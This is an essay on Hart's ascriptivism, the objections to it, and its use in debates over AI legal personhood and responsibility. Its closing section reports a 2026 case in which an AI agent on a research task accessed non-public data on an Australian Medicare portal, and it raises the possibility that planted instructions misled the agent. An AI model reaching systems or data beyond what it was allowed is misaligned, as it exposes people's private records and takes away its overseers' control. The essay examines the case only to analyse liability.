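# H.L.A. Hart's ascriptivism and constructivist views of AI responsibility

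## What did Hart mean when he said that responsibility is ascribed, not described?

Ascriptivism is the view that a sentence such as "He did it" mainly assigns responsibility to someone rather than reporting a fact about him. The Oxford philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed it in his 1949 paper "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights", and later withdrew it. Arguments about artificial intelligence raise a similar question, whether people discover that a machine is responsible or make it responsible by treating it that way. Four terms recur in those arguments. Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or duties in law. Something with moral standing matters morally in its own right, so others can owe it something. A constructivist account holds that people create responsibility or legal personhood through social or legal practice rather than discover it in the bearer's nature.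 A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm for which no human seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility.

### A barrister among philosophers of language

Tony Honoré, in *H.L.A. Hart*, records that Hart practised at the Chancery Bar from 1932 to 1940, spent the war in MI5, the British security service, and became philosophy tutor at New College, Oxford, in 1945. The philosopher Mary Warnock (2004), in *A man who loved liberty and the law*, notes that the philosophy he had to teach had changed almost beyond recognition since he finished his own degree in 1929.

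The new manner was ordinary language philosophy. Its practitioners looked closely at how people use words before building theories on them, and hoped to expose the misuses of language behind many philosophical claims, as Urmson (1998) explains in *Austin, John Langshaw (1911–60)*. J.L. Austin, a leading figure in it, soon taught seminars with Hart. According to Warnock, Hart supplied legal examples of the many ways an accused person can fend off a charge of responsibility. Much of the argument in Hart's 1949 paper depends on such excuses.

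The idea of the performative utterance, in which saying something is a way of doing it, came from Austin. Someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not reporting one. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), Austin dated the underlying views to 1939, and he had used them in print in 1946, three years before Hart's paper. He identifies performative utterances by two features. They don't describe or report anything and are neither true nor false, and uttering one is, or is part of, doing something that people wouldn't normally call just talking. His first example is "I do" in a marriage ceremony.

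Many performative utterances look like statements on the page. Austin called it the “descriptive fallacy” to take them for reports on the strength of their grammar, and Hart thought that philosophers of action had made a mistake of this sort. They regarded “He did it” as primarily descriptive. In a sentence that the legal philosopher Luís Duarte d’Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, quotes from the paper, Hart replied that its principal function is “what I venture to call ascriptive”. An ascriptive utterance, in this sense, assigns responsibility or a right to someone; a descriptive one reports a fact about him. (The name “ascriptivism” is not Hart’s. His critic Peter Geach coined it in 1960.)

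### Contracts and the word “unless”

Hart took his model from contract law. A student of English law learns that a valid contract requires at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance, sometimes a written memorandum, and "consideration", which is what each side gives in return for what it gets. In a passage that Duarte d'Almeida reproduces, Hart argues that a student who knows only these conditions does not fully understand what a contract is. The student must also learn what can follow the word "unless", because a claim that there is a valid contract can fail even when every condition is met, for example if one party lied to or threatened the other.

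Hart called concepts with this feature "defeasible", a word he borrowed from property law because he found no ordinary English word for the feature. In property law, an interest is defeasible if the holder keeps it unless certain events happen. Similarly, a defeasible concept applies when its usual conditions hold, unless a recognised exception or defence defeats the claim.

Adding the exceptions to the definition of "contract" as further conditions, such as "no lies" and "no threats", would lose the difference between what a claim needs at the start and what can defeat it. A person who relies on a contract has to show that there was an offer and an acceptance. He does not have to begin by ruling out every possible defence, because it is generally for the other side to raise one. Hart remarked that the words "conditional" and "negative" had the wrong implications for what he meant, but the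 remark alone does not settle the matter. *Philosophical Notes on Responsibility*, by the American philosopher Jesse De Boer (1956), follows Hart's argument closely and adds that nobody can complete the list, because courts work from precedents and the number of precedents is usually not closed. This reason is weaker, since many plainly descriptive words also lack exact boundaries.

A court has to determine what happened and then judge that certain legal consequences attach to it. On De Boer's account, this judgment does not follow from the facts by logic alone, as one report of fact may follow from another. The facts give the court good grounds for the judgment, but only within a system of legal institutions. A defendant can therefore resist either by denying the facts or by accepting all of them and pleading that his case falls under a recognised exception. The judge is still not free to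 decide as she pleases, because on Hart's view too, a judgment that the facts do not support is a bad one.

The application to criminal law is more contentious. De Boer, following Hart, thinks that to call an act voluntary is to say that no plea such as accident, provocation or insanity succeeded. On this view, the pleas are grounds for lifting or reducing responsibility, not evidence that some inner state was absent, because "voluntary" has no further content. De Boer therefore thinks jurists and philosophers are mistaken to look for a "mental element" that is present in the guilty and missing in everyone else, a search encouraged by the old Latin maxim that an act is not guilty unless the mind is guilty. De Boer finds a similar approach in Aristotle, who spends about a sentence on what a voluntary act is and nearly all the rest of his discussion on compulsion and ignorance, which make an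 act not voluntary.

### The watch and the field

Sentences about ownership show both uses of language. When a father hands his gold watch to his son and says “This is yours”, the words normally transfer the father’s rights. They don’t inform the son of anything, because the watch was not his a moment earlier. Hart noted that lawyers called such language “operative words” and that it matched what Austin called “performatory”.

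A landowner showing visitors round his estate might point to a field and say “This is mine.” He is giving them information without transferring any right, and if the field belongs to his neighbour, what he has said is false. Hart accepted this as a purely descriptive use of the same kind of sentence. He also noted that, besides making gifts, people use such sentences to claim rights, to recognise rights that others claim, and to ascribe rights that nobody has claimed. The grammar doesn't show how a sentence is being used, so one has to look at the occasion.

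Ownership mattered to Hart for a second reason. One cannot find the difference between De Boer's examples, “A is holding a piece of earth” and “A owns a piece of property”, by inspecting the man and the soil, however closely. To explain it, one has to mention the laws a legislature has made, the decisions of courts, and the claims people make and recognise. Hart wanted to say the same about what a person does.

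### “Smith hit her”

Suppose we see a blow and say “Smith hit her”, but then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to hit him with a hammer, that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is insane. As Duarte d’Almeida sets out Hart’s claim, we would then take back “He did it”, or at least refuse to say it without some qualification, even though nobody disputes the blow. If our first judgment had merely described what we saw, we would have no reason to retract it. Hart concludes that it was an “ascription of liability justified by the facts”.

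Of the four cases, accident supports Hart best, because "He didn't hit her, she walked into the hammer" is a natural thing to say. With self-defence and the bully, most speakers would surely agree that Smith hit her and then explain why. Hart's allowance for a qualified "He did it" covers these cases, but it weakens his argument, because the qualification may remove only the blame and leave the report of what Smith did unchanged.

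An opponent might also say that "hit" described a movement together with an intention all along, so the new information showed the description to be false. Hart considered this view, on which the various defences are all signs that the same psychological element is missing. It is hard to say which element that is, since the man with the nail did not mean to touch her but the man defending himself did. Their pleas are alike because of our rules, which accept both as reasons for not holding someone responsible in the ordinary way.

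De Boer identifies two theories of action that Hart rejected. On the older theory, an action is a bodily movement caused by a simultaneous mental event. On a more recent one, "A did it" means that A's body moved and that, for instance, it would not have moved as it did if he had chosen differently. Both theories treat action as a physical or mental fact about the agent that a sufficiently good observer could establish. For Hart, the step from "A's body moved in violent contact with B's" to "A hit B" is like the step from holding earth to owning land. De Boer writes that our actions are ours much as our property is, and not as our teeth are.

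Hart concludes that action is a social concept, "logically dependent on accepted rules of conduct", whether legal or moral. The concept has to be explained by listing the exceptions that defeat a claim that someone acted, because no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture it. In its strongest form, Hart's view is hard to believe, because it seems to imply that people with no rules for holding one another to account would move their bodies but never perform actions.

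Comparing the watch with the blow tends to hide a difference between them. The father's words can give the watch away because he owns it. A bystander who says "He did it" has no such power over Smith. If she has the wrong man, her words do not make Smith responsible, and they are closer to a claim than to a gift. By contrast, *Ascriptive speech act and legal language* (Ogleznev, 2016) argues that a judge who says "Guilty" gives the accused a legal status that did not exist before, and that ascriptive speech belongs to legal language alone. Its test case is a wedding, where "I now pronounce you husband and wife" is ascriptive when an official says it, but not when a priest says it in a ceremony that has no effect in civil law. This thesis is narrower than Hart's, which included ordinary talk, and easier to defend, because a court has rules about whose words count.

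Hart accepted that sentences like “He did it” can describe as well as ascribe. Verbs of action, he wrote, have “an important descriptive use”, especially in the present and the future. “She is painting the fence” and “He will walk to work tomorrow”, for example, ordinarily hold nobody to account. The ascriptive use is mainly in the past tense, and Hart thought the importance of the descriptive use obscures it. His claim is therefore about the main function of sentences we use after the event to say that somebody did something. Duarte d’Almeida still considers the concession damaging, because if the same words serve both purposes, remarks like these cannot by themselves support a theory of what the words mean.

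### Ascription and defeasibility

The paper contains two theses that Hart did not keep apart. The first is that people use sentences such as “He did it” mainly to ascribe responsibility. The second is that the concepts of contract, property and action are defeasible, so they cannot be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. As Duarte d’Almeida shows, Hart used “descriptive concept” and “concept definable by necessary and sufficient conditions” as if they meant the same. So when he had argued that action cannot be defined in that way, he thought he had also shown that it is not descriptive.

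Hart's own example of a landowner shows that a concept can be defeasible even in a sentence that ascribes nothing to anyone. When the landowner tells his visitors that the field is his, he is only describing. But his ownership is still defeasible, because a flaw in the sale through which he acquired the field could defeat it. A sentence can also ascribe responsibility without relying on a defeasible concept. Suppose a shared house has a rule that whoever's name is on the rota pays for breakages that day, with no "unless" clause and no excuses allowed. Telling someone "You were on the rota" after a breakage then ascribes responsibility for the bill to them.

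Hart's thesis about defeasibility has also been received much better than his thesis about ascription. In *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, the computer scientist Ronald Loui (1995) credits the 1949 paper with perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility, and says readers have uniformly found this its most agreeable part. Philosophers now use the notion in epistemology and ethics as well as in law. The thesis about ascription drew most of the criticism, and Hart later called it a mistake.

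## Why did Hart give the view up, and was he right to?

Hart named two critics when he disowned the 1949 paper. Peter Geach had objected that ascriptivism is wrong about what sentences like "He did it" mean, and George Pitcher had objected that most of what people do raises no question of blame. The objections are independent, so a defender of Hart has to answer both.

### Geach and the "if" clause

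Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, stated his objection in a note of five pages, and he developed it five years later. It is easiest to see in a short argument about Smith:

1. If Smith hit her, he owes her an apology.
2. Smith hit her.
3. So he owes her an apology.

Logicians call this form of argument modus ponens. Anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3, but only if "Smith hit her" means the same in both lines. Suppose someone argues, "If Jones is at the bank, his feet are wet. Jones is at the bank. Therefore, his feet are wet." The conclusion doesn't follow if "bank" means a riverside the first time and a place that keeps money the second.

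Suppose the meaning of "Smith hit her" in line 2 lies in the act of ascribing responsibility to Smith, which Hart thought was the sentence's main use. Someone who says only line 1 ascribes nothing to Smith, since she may think he is innocent or have no idea what happened. The words would then mean different things in the two lines, and the argument would be as bad as the one about the bank. But it is plainly a good argument, so the words must mean the same in both lines. Since the speaker of line 1 ascribes nothing, that meaning can't be the act of ascribing. This is called the embedding objection because the "if" clause embeds the sentence in a longer one.

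Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying idea that a thought has the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. He believed that Hart and other Oxford philosophers had confused calling a thing bad with applying the word "bad" to it. Someone who says "If gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad" applies the word to gambling but does not condemn gambling. To condemn it she has to assert that it is bad, and she can do that only because the word already has a meaning. Geach thought the same was true of "intentional" and "done on purpose". The American philosopher John Searle had made the same point in 1962, as Duarte d'Almeida notes, and later called the mistake the "speech act fallacy".

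Hart had allowed that verbs of action also have a descriptive use, so he might have replied that line 1 contains that use and line 2 the ascriptive one. Geach anticipated this reply. He wrote that the same words can have different uses on different occasions, but not when they work together as premises of one valid argument. If "Smith hit her" has a descriptive content in line 1, it has the same content in line 2, even when a witness says it in court while pointing at Smith. The witness accuses Smith by stating that he hit her. Geach did not dispute that people condemn and accuse by saying such things, but he denied that accusing someone is an alternative to stating something about him.

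### Actions that nobody is blaming anyone for

Pitcher's "Hart on Action and Responsibility" (1960) attacks Hart's choice of example. A man who hits a woman has done something "wrongful, or at least apparently wrongful" (quoted by Duarte d'Almeida), so people who report it are usually accusing him. Nobody accuses anyone by saying "She closed the window" or "He walked to work". Geach agreed that for hundreds of ordinary acts it would be "absurdly solemn" to talk of imputation and excuse. He also considered "He hit her" said of a man who shot a lioness. The sentence could then be mere narrative, and it is hard to believe that its logical character changes when the victim is a woman. Duarte d'Almeida lists more than a dozen other works, published between 1951 and 2007, that make or extend this criticism.

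Pitcher's objection is less famous than Geach's but stronger against what Hart wrote. Hart's claim was about the principal function of past-tense sentences. Even if Geach's embedding objection shows that these sentences don't mean that someone is responsible, people might still use them mostly to hold one another responsible. But that looks false too when we consider ordinary reports that someone opened a window or walked to work.

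A defender could try a milder notion of responsibility. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) discusses the philosopher J.R. Lucas's remark that in ordinary life people want to know who is responsible less to blame him than to ask him why he did it. On this reading, "He walked to work" picks out the person who can answer for the walk. That is far more plausible than blame, but one of Gardner's own cases counts against it. A man with a compulsion has checked twenty times that his door is locked and goes back to check again. Gardner says the checking is undoubtedly the man's action, yet he is not responsible for it in the sense that he can give an intelligible reason for it. A defender could weaken the notion further and say that it still makes sense to ask him why, whether or not he has an answer. But then "responsible" means little more than "the one who did it", so it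 can't explain what doing something is.

Geach separated the two ideas in the opposite direction, with a story about a community that punishes even accidental killing with death. A man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demanded his life. The chief told the culprit to stand under the tree and invited the brother to climb up, fall off and break the culprit's neck. The brother declined. He may still have thought that the culprit deserved to die, but he evidently knew the difference between falling on someone deliberately and just falling. The story counts against Hart even if it is invented. This community does not accept accident as a plea, so if "voluntary" meant only that no accepted plea had succeeded, the fall would count as voluntary, yet the community's members can see that it was not.

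Geach himself held that to ascribe an act to someone is to describe what caused it, and he pointed out that the Greek words for "cause" and "responsible" are closely related. He admitted that he had no adequate account of causation, especially of the kind involved when people knowingly move their own bodies. His objections to ascriptivism do not depend on this causal view or establish it.

### The retraction

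Hart left the 1949 paper out of his collection *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), and cited Geach and Pitcher in the preface to explain why. He explained his mistake in the introduction to *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983). He now accepted a distinction between the meaning of an utterance and its force, which is what a speaker does in making it. "The ice is thin" has one meaning, but a skater may say it as a report, a warning or an excuse for going home. Hart credited Austin with the foundations of this distinction and admitted that he had not yet mastered it when he gave his inaugural lecture in 1953.

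Hart also admitted that the confusion had led him to deny, wrongly, that statements of legal rights and duties are descriptive. This admission affects the half of the 1949 paper about ownership. Nobody would own a field without law, but once the law has made Jones the owner, "Jones owns the field" can still describe a fact.

In a 1988 interview with the legal scholar David Sugarman, quoted by Duarte d'Almeida, Hart said of the paper that "there were some things which were quite useful and true in it". He didn't say which. He thought its central mistake was the claim that to say a person has done an action is to ascribe the action to them and not to describe it.

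### Does anything survive Geach?

Duarte d'Almeida thinks that Hart gave in too easily, at least to Geach. He finds three claims in the paper:

- Nobody can explain the meaning of "He did it" on the model of a description, which for Hart meant by giving necessary and sufficient conditions.
- People who say "He did it" on its own are characteristically ascribing responsibility.
- The claim about meaning follows from the claim about what people are doing when they speak.

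Geach refutes only the inference from use to meaning. That defeats a philosopher who has no other reason for his view of meaning. But someone might doubt that "bad" describes anything because she can't see what sort of fact it would describe, and Geach's argument gives her no reason to stop doubting. She would still have to explain what "bad" means in an "if" clause, as Duarte d'Almeida accepts.

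He argues that Hart did have another reason, which is that action is a defeasible concept. He points out that Hart never suggests a judge's words about a contract have a special non-descriptive use, and that Hart's whole case against defining "contract" rests on the exceptions that can defeat a claim. Since Hart modelled action on contract, his argument about action ought to be the same. If so, it doesn't depend on his remarks about ascribing responsibility, and he could have dropped them and kept the rest.

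Duarte d'Almeida's reading of the paper is persuasive, but it does not save ascriptivism. Suppose a lawyer says, "If there is a valid contract, the builder has to finish the roof." The sentence makes sense even if nobody has yet decided whether there is a valid contract, because "there is a valid contract" has a content that may be true or false. It means, roughly, that the usual conditions hold and no defence defeats the claim. Defeasible concepts survive the embedding objection because they have such a content, whether or not anyone is ascribing anything. Duarte d'Almeida therefore rescues the thesis that action is a defeasible concept by setting aside the ascriptivist thesis that gave the paper its title. He allows that the paper may have deserved retraction on other grounds. Gardner, too, thinks that Hart disowned it "over-hastily", in a note that recommends its discussion of defeasibility.

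In *Meaning and Deeds*, Merrill Ring tries more boldly to keep the act of speaking in the meaning of the words. Searle thought that "I promise" is, by its meaning, a way of promising, but someone who says "If he promises to come, we'll wait" promises nothing. Searle's solution was that, in the "if" clause, the speaker supposes that someone does what people do by saying "I promise". Ring replies that an ascriptivist can say the same about "good", whose meaning on this view includes commending. Someone who says "If the cake is good" supposes the act that people perform when they say "That is good". Ring gives up the claim that sentences like "That is good" are neither true nor false, which he considers a mistake that early ascriptivists made by modelling everything on promises.

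Ring argues only about "good", and his solution does not transfer easily to Hart's case. If line 1 of the argument about Smith supposed only that somebody ascribes the blow to him, it would be false, because a false accusation doesn't leave Smith owing an apology. The defender has to suppose that the ascription is correct and then say what makes it correct, and the obvious answer is that Smith hit her.

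Others defend less of the original view, or defend it differently. Loui judges even its most contentious part, that ascribing an act implies responsibility, "not as mistaken as some have taken it to be". Duarte d'Almeida counts Stoecker (2007), in *Action and Responsibility*, among the writers who have tried to rebuild part of Hart's idea by explaining action through responsibility. Denaro (2012), in *Moral Harm and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the concepts of moral harm and moral responsibility depend on each other, and uses this circularity to support a restricted ascriptivism. A version restricted to moral responsibility, rather than covering action in general, at least avoids Pitcher's counterexamples about windows and walks.

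Hart was right to withdraw the claim that "He did it" is an ascription rather than a description. He had less reason to give up the idea that the concept of action is defeasible, and he did not give it up entirely. In later work he still held that "voluntary action" is best understood as excluding the various excuses.

### Capacity and a fair opportunity

By the late 1960s Hart was asking a different question about responsibility. In "Varieties of Responsibility" (1967), which he reprinted in the postscript to *Punishment and Responsibility*, he distinguished four senses of "responsible". A lifeguard has role-responsibility for the swimmers' safety because protecting them is her job. If a child drowns, a strong current may have causal responsibility for the death, since things as well as people can be responsible in this sense. If the lifeguard was asleep, she may have liability-responsibility,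 which means that she meets the conditions for punishment or blame, or for having to pay compensation. Capacity-responsibility concerns whether she is responsible for her actions at all.

Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what law or morality requires, to deliberate and decide about it, and to act on the decision. In a passage Gardner quotes, Hart says the expression refers "not to a legal status" but to complex psychological characteristics of persons. That is why it makes sense to describe somebody's responsibility as diminished or impaired, and not only as present or absent.

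Hart made these abilities a condition of just punishment. Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility* that Hart thought the purpose of a system of punishment was to reduce future wrongdoing, but that this purpose could not settle whom to punish. Punishing an innocent person might deter others effectively. Hart therefore added a separate requirement that the law punish people only if, at the time of the offence, they had the ordinary bodily and mental abilities needed to obey it and a fair opportunity to use them.

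Hart thought the law should punish only people who could have obeyed it, because this protects their freedom to plan a life that avoids punishment. Laws that punish people regardless of what they knew or could control take this freedom away, much as secret and retroactive laws do. Hart called such strict liability "odious" and would accept it, if at all, only for the sake of some overriding social good.

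Hart still rejected the theories of action that he had rejected in 1949, and still denied that a special mental event, such as a desire to move one's muscles, marks every voluntary act. He thought that foresight and intention mattered, but that they were not in themselves what made punishment fair.

The pleas now had something in common, however. In 1949, accident, threats and insanity were alike only because accepted rules excused them all. By Hart's later standard, the man who accidentally hit someone while hammering in a nail had no fair chance to avoid the blow, the man under threat had little, and the insane man may have lacked the capacity to obey the law. Self-defence is different, because the man who hits an attacker could have held back but the law permits him not to. Hart could use his later standard to criticise the rules themselves. If a legal system abolishes the insanity plea,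 its courts can convict people who were incapable of obeying the law. By Hart's standard, those convictions are unjust because of the people's incapacity, which is a fact the courts did not create.

The later requirement isn't a direct replacement for the earlier theory, because it concerns who may fairly be punished rather than what "He did it" means. It also leaves much for the rules to decide, since nobody becomes liable to punishment just by being sane and well informed. Gardner adds that, on Hart's account, guilt only removes an objection to punishing someone, and the reason to punish has to come from preventing future wrongs.

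Rules can assign roles and impose liabilities, but Gardner argues that they can't create the underlying capacity. He distinguishes two meanings of "holding someone responsible": concluding that she is responsible and making her so. A court that orders someone to pay compensation can make her responsible in the sense of liable. It can't give her what Gardner calls basic responsibility, the ability to explain one's conduct by giving reasons, which he takes to be what Hart meant by capacity-responsibility. Gardner thinks Hart was wrong to treat this ability as merely psychological, because a being who can use reasons can't sensibly ask for a reason to use them, and so the ability matters morally even if no rule says it does. But he agrees that it is not a legal status. A legislature could instruct officials to treat babies as responsible for what they do, but Gardner calls this a legal fiction,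 since it wouldn't make the babies any more able to follow rules.

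## Can the law make an AI system responsible by treating it as responsible?

A legislature that can order officials to treat babies as responsible can also order them to treat computer programs as responsible. Several writers on AI think it sometimes should. Most of them never mention Hart's 1949 paper, but the Polish legal scholar Sylwia Wojtczak openly builds on it.

### Hart's sentence with a new subject

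Wojtczak (2021), in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity*, calls legal subjectivity, her term for legal personhood, "ascriptive in a Hartian sense". She quotes Hart's statement that action is a social concept, ascriptive rather than descriptive, and replaces his "an action" with "a legal subjectivity". In her view, lawmakers and judges who call something a legal subject "do not describe anything". She cites Hart's 1949 paper but doesn't mention that he withdrew it or that Geach had objected to it.

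Hart's thesis is easier to believe about legal subjects than about actions, because there were no legal subjects before there was law, and a lawmaker's words, unlike a bystander's, can change somebody's legal position. But the embedding objection still applies. Suppose a parliament is debating whether to make an AI system a legal subject, and a lawyer tells a client, "If this system is a legal subject, it can own property." The lawyer is not making the system a legal subject, and has no power to. If the parliament then makes it one, the client can add the premise that the system is a legal subject and conclude that it can own property. This follows only if "is a legal subject" means the same thing in both premises, so its meaning can't be the act of declaring something a legal subject.

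Wojtczak could repair her account by accepting that a declaration can create a status that later statements truly describe. A statute can make an AI system a legal subject, and a clerk who later calls it one states a fact, just as the son in Hart's example would if he said the next day that the watch was his. This fits Hart's 1983 concession about statements of legal rights. It also removes a tension in Wojtczak's paper, where she later calls legal subjectivity a social fact. And it separates lawmakers from judges, whom she treats alike. A judge who applies an existing statute can be wrong about whether something is a legal subject, and a higher court can correct the mistake.

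Most of Wojtczak's argument still holds after this change. She mainly argues against the belief that legal subjects need sentience and reason. The law already recognises people who have little of either because of age or illness, and New Zealand and India have recognised rivers. Her own criterion is presence in social life, which need not be active. If her brother fell into a coma, his wife would still be his wife and Wojtczak's sister-in-law, so he would keep his place among them. She also thinks autonomy matters less than people suppose. Even the most autonomous car would usually be only a means of travel, whereas a supervised chatbot might lead someone to sign a contract or decide against suicide.

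However, presence alone doesn't settle whether something should become a legal subject. When society values it only as an instrument, Wojtczak bases the decision on the amount and kind of that value, so her case for present AI systems depends on whether personhood would be useful. She thinks it would, because an injured person could claim against one party instead of pursuing the producer, the user, the trainer and the supplier of the data. This practical argument doesn't require a theory about what lawmakers' sentences mean.

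### The same conclusion without Hart

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, defends a similar freedom for lawmakers without citing Hart. She examines an argument that she finds implicit in much writing on AI:

- An entity that lacks certain characteristics, such as consciousness, intentions or free will, cannot be legally responsible.
- AI systems lack these characteristics.
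- So AI systems cannot be legally responsible.

Waltermann rejects the opening premise regardless of what is true of AI. People make the law, and its content has varied widely over time. Medieval courts held animals criminally responsible, and until 1957 a married woman in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without her husband's consent. Dutch wives' mental capacities did not change when the law did. These examples show that the law can assign legal status without regard to mental capacity, but they give little reason to think it should.

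Her answer is right about legal responsibility, and it doesn't require ascriptivism. People also made the border between the Netherlands and Belgium, and a map can still describe it correctly or incorrectly.

Lawmakers can use the same power to refuse personhood to artificial intelligence, as Idaho did by statute in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws list AI alongside animals and parts of the natural environment, so they don't depend on any finding about what goes on inside a machine. In Idaho, the statement "This system is a legal person" is false, and would be even if the system were conscious.

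Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further than Waltermann. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve problems, and they think lawmakers can confer some of these without the others. An AI system might be able to make contracts and pay damages without having a vote, and without anyone believing that it is conscious. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the vessel itself, and a court can have it seized and sold.

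Leibo and colleagues cite two of Hart's later books but not the 1949 paper. In one way they are closer to that paper than Wojtczak is, because they don't think that calling something a person describes how it really is. They ask only whether it is useful to talk that way. This position is hard to maintain once their scheme is running. They discuss registers of AI agents, and before seizing an agent's assets, a court would have to find out whether the agent was registered. It couldn't settle that by asking whether registration would be useful. They also extend the view to moral personhood, where it is much more contentious and there is no register to consult.

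### Capacities that a statute cannot create

A statute cannot give an AI system the capacity to follow rules, just as it cannot give babies that capacity. An opponent could therefore accept that the law *can* hold AI systems responsible and still object that it *should* hold only real agents responsible. Waltermann replies that people are less like the "real agents" of this argument than they suppose. She cites a 2005 study in which people compared a man and a woman as candidates for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They preferred the man whichever description he had, and apparently believed that the job required his particular strength. In another experiment, 67% of people who had just unscrambled sentences containing words about rudeness interrupted a conversation, against 38% of a control group. She also describes people who believed they had chosen which finger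 to move, although researchers had caused the movement by magnetically stimulating their brains.

Waltermann concludes from this that the intuition that only humans are real agents is not, by itself, a good enough reason to exclude AI. She doesn't claim to have proved that human agency is unreal. Her conclusion is a fair reply to someone who relies on intuition alone, but it does little to weaken Hart's later view, which requires only ordinary abilities and a fair chance to use them. For example, someone who interrupts because of the words he has just read can presumably still keep quiet when a judge tells him to.

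Some constructivists therefore attack the idea of capacity itself. Suppose a tired nurse misreads a label and gives a patient the wrong dose. Given every fact about that moment, including her tiredness, either she was bound to misread it or it was a matter of chance. We say that she could have read it correctly because we ignore some facts, such as her tiredness, and keep others, such as her training. Our practices determine which facts we ignore. On this argument, we attribute capacity and responsibility in the same judgment, so capacity can't justify responsibility. The only reason left for holding anyone liable, human or machine, is that doing so has good consequences.

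The argument does show that "She could have read it" is incomplete until someone says which circumstances count. But once they have, whether she could have read it is no longer up to them. Researchers can test how often trained nurses misread labels after a long shift, and no statute will change the result. Testers can also give an AI agent a prohibition in many wordings and see whether it complies.

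An appeal to good consequences doesn't clearly favour AI liability either. Fining a program has no effect on it if it takes no account of fines. The fine may lead developers to build safer programs, but a legislature can get that effect by fining the developers directly.

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that even a robot with every capacity required for moral agency would not be morally responsible. They draw on Alfred Mele's view that autonomy depends partly on an agent's history, and conclude that robots lack the autonomy responsibility requires because they are engineered. An obvious objection is that people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. To answer this, they would need to identify a relevant difference between engineering and upbringing, perhaps that a growing child can come to examine and reject what her parents taught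 her. That difference might not hold for a machine that could do the same with its training. The argument also concerns moral rather than legal responsibility, and courts order companies to pay damages without first deciding whether the companies are autonomous in Mele's sense.

An account of AI responsibility can also leave out the question of capacity. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) use Hart's later taxonomy to map who is responsible for what when an AI system causes harm. In their main example, a fictitious collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one, the AI system can be a cause of the collision and can have tasks, but it can't have legal or moral duties, be held liable or be blamed. They leave out capacity-responsibility, explaining in a footnote that they assume people have it. That is reasonable for engineers who want to trace human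 responsibility, but capacity is the part of Hart's taxonomy that would help to decide whether an AI system could ever be more than a cause. Porter and colleagues mostly assume an answer to that question, adding only that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do.

### Who pays

Critics of AI personhood also worry that people would use it to escape liability. A company could let an AI system take risks as a separate legal person and leave the victims to sue a defendant with no money. Something similar happened to the creditors of the International Tin Council, which a group of states had set up. When the price of tin collapsed in 1985, the council could not pay its debts, and the English courts refused to make the member states pay them.

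Waltermann answers that a legal system can hold both the AI system and the people behind it responsible. She cites the non-binding Principles of European Tort Law, under which several parties can be liable for the same damage and the victim may claim the full amount from any one of them. Wojtczak would require insurance, or funding from those who profit from the system. These safeguards could work if lawmakers adopt them in time, but they also make personhood seem less necessary. If the developer is still liable for the whole loss and is insured for it, the victim gains little from being able to sue the software as well.

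The case for AI personhood is therefore strongest for agents that have no owner. Even here, the comparison with ships is imperfect. A ship is valuable and there is only one of it, so a court that seizes it can raise money and stop it from sailing. An agent might have spent its money and copied itself elsewhere. To address this, Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to register and put down a deposit that they would lose if they broke the rules, and having the companies that supply the underlying AI models refuse service to agents without valid credentials. Measures like these would matter far more to a victim than whether the statute called the agent a "person".

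### The Medicare breach

A recent case illustrates these distinctions. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed public and non-public data on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the incident in a speech to the United Nations. He also told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed at how slowly the company had disclosed it. The following application of Hart's ideas to these facts does not come from the news reports.

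"The agent did it" is a description. It means that this software, not an employee at a keyboard, sent the requests to the portal, and server logs could show that to be false. Whether it also ascribes responsibility depends on who is speaking. OpenAI might say it as an excuse, implying that no employee decided to enter the portal. The prime minister would more likely say it to accuse OpenAI. The sentence means the same whether the speaker is moving responsibility away from the company or placing it there. Hart's later distinction between meaning and force explains this easily, but his 1949 theory does not.

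The case also has an example of the kind of retraction that interested Hart. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, writes that the agent "hacked" the portal and "accessed" files. If the files turned out to have been open to anyone who typed in the right address, we would take back "hacked" and keep "accessed". The claim that the agent hacked the portal is therefore defeasible, but we would retract it because it implies that the access was unauthorised, which would be a false description.

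The agent is not a legal person, so any legal liability would have to fall on OpenAI, individuals, or others involved. They could use familiar defences. Someone accused of an offence that requires knowledge could say that he did not know the agent would enter the portal. OpenAI could answer a negligence claim by arguing that it took reasonable precautions and could not have foreseen the breach. If an outsider had planted instructions that misled the agent, the company could try to shift the blame to the outsider. Similar considerations affect moral blame, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three usual conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act.

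Perhaps nobody meets all three conditions for the whole of what happened. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, after software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of earlier accident reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analysts who studied the accidents found it hard to blame any single person. It would have been true to tell the patients' families that the machine did it, but they would have learned very little about who should answer for the overdoses.

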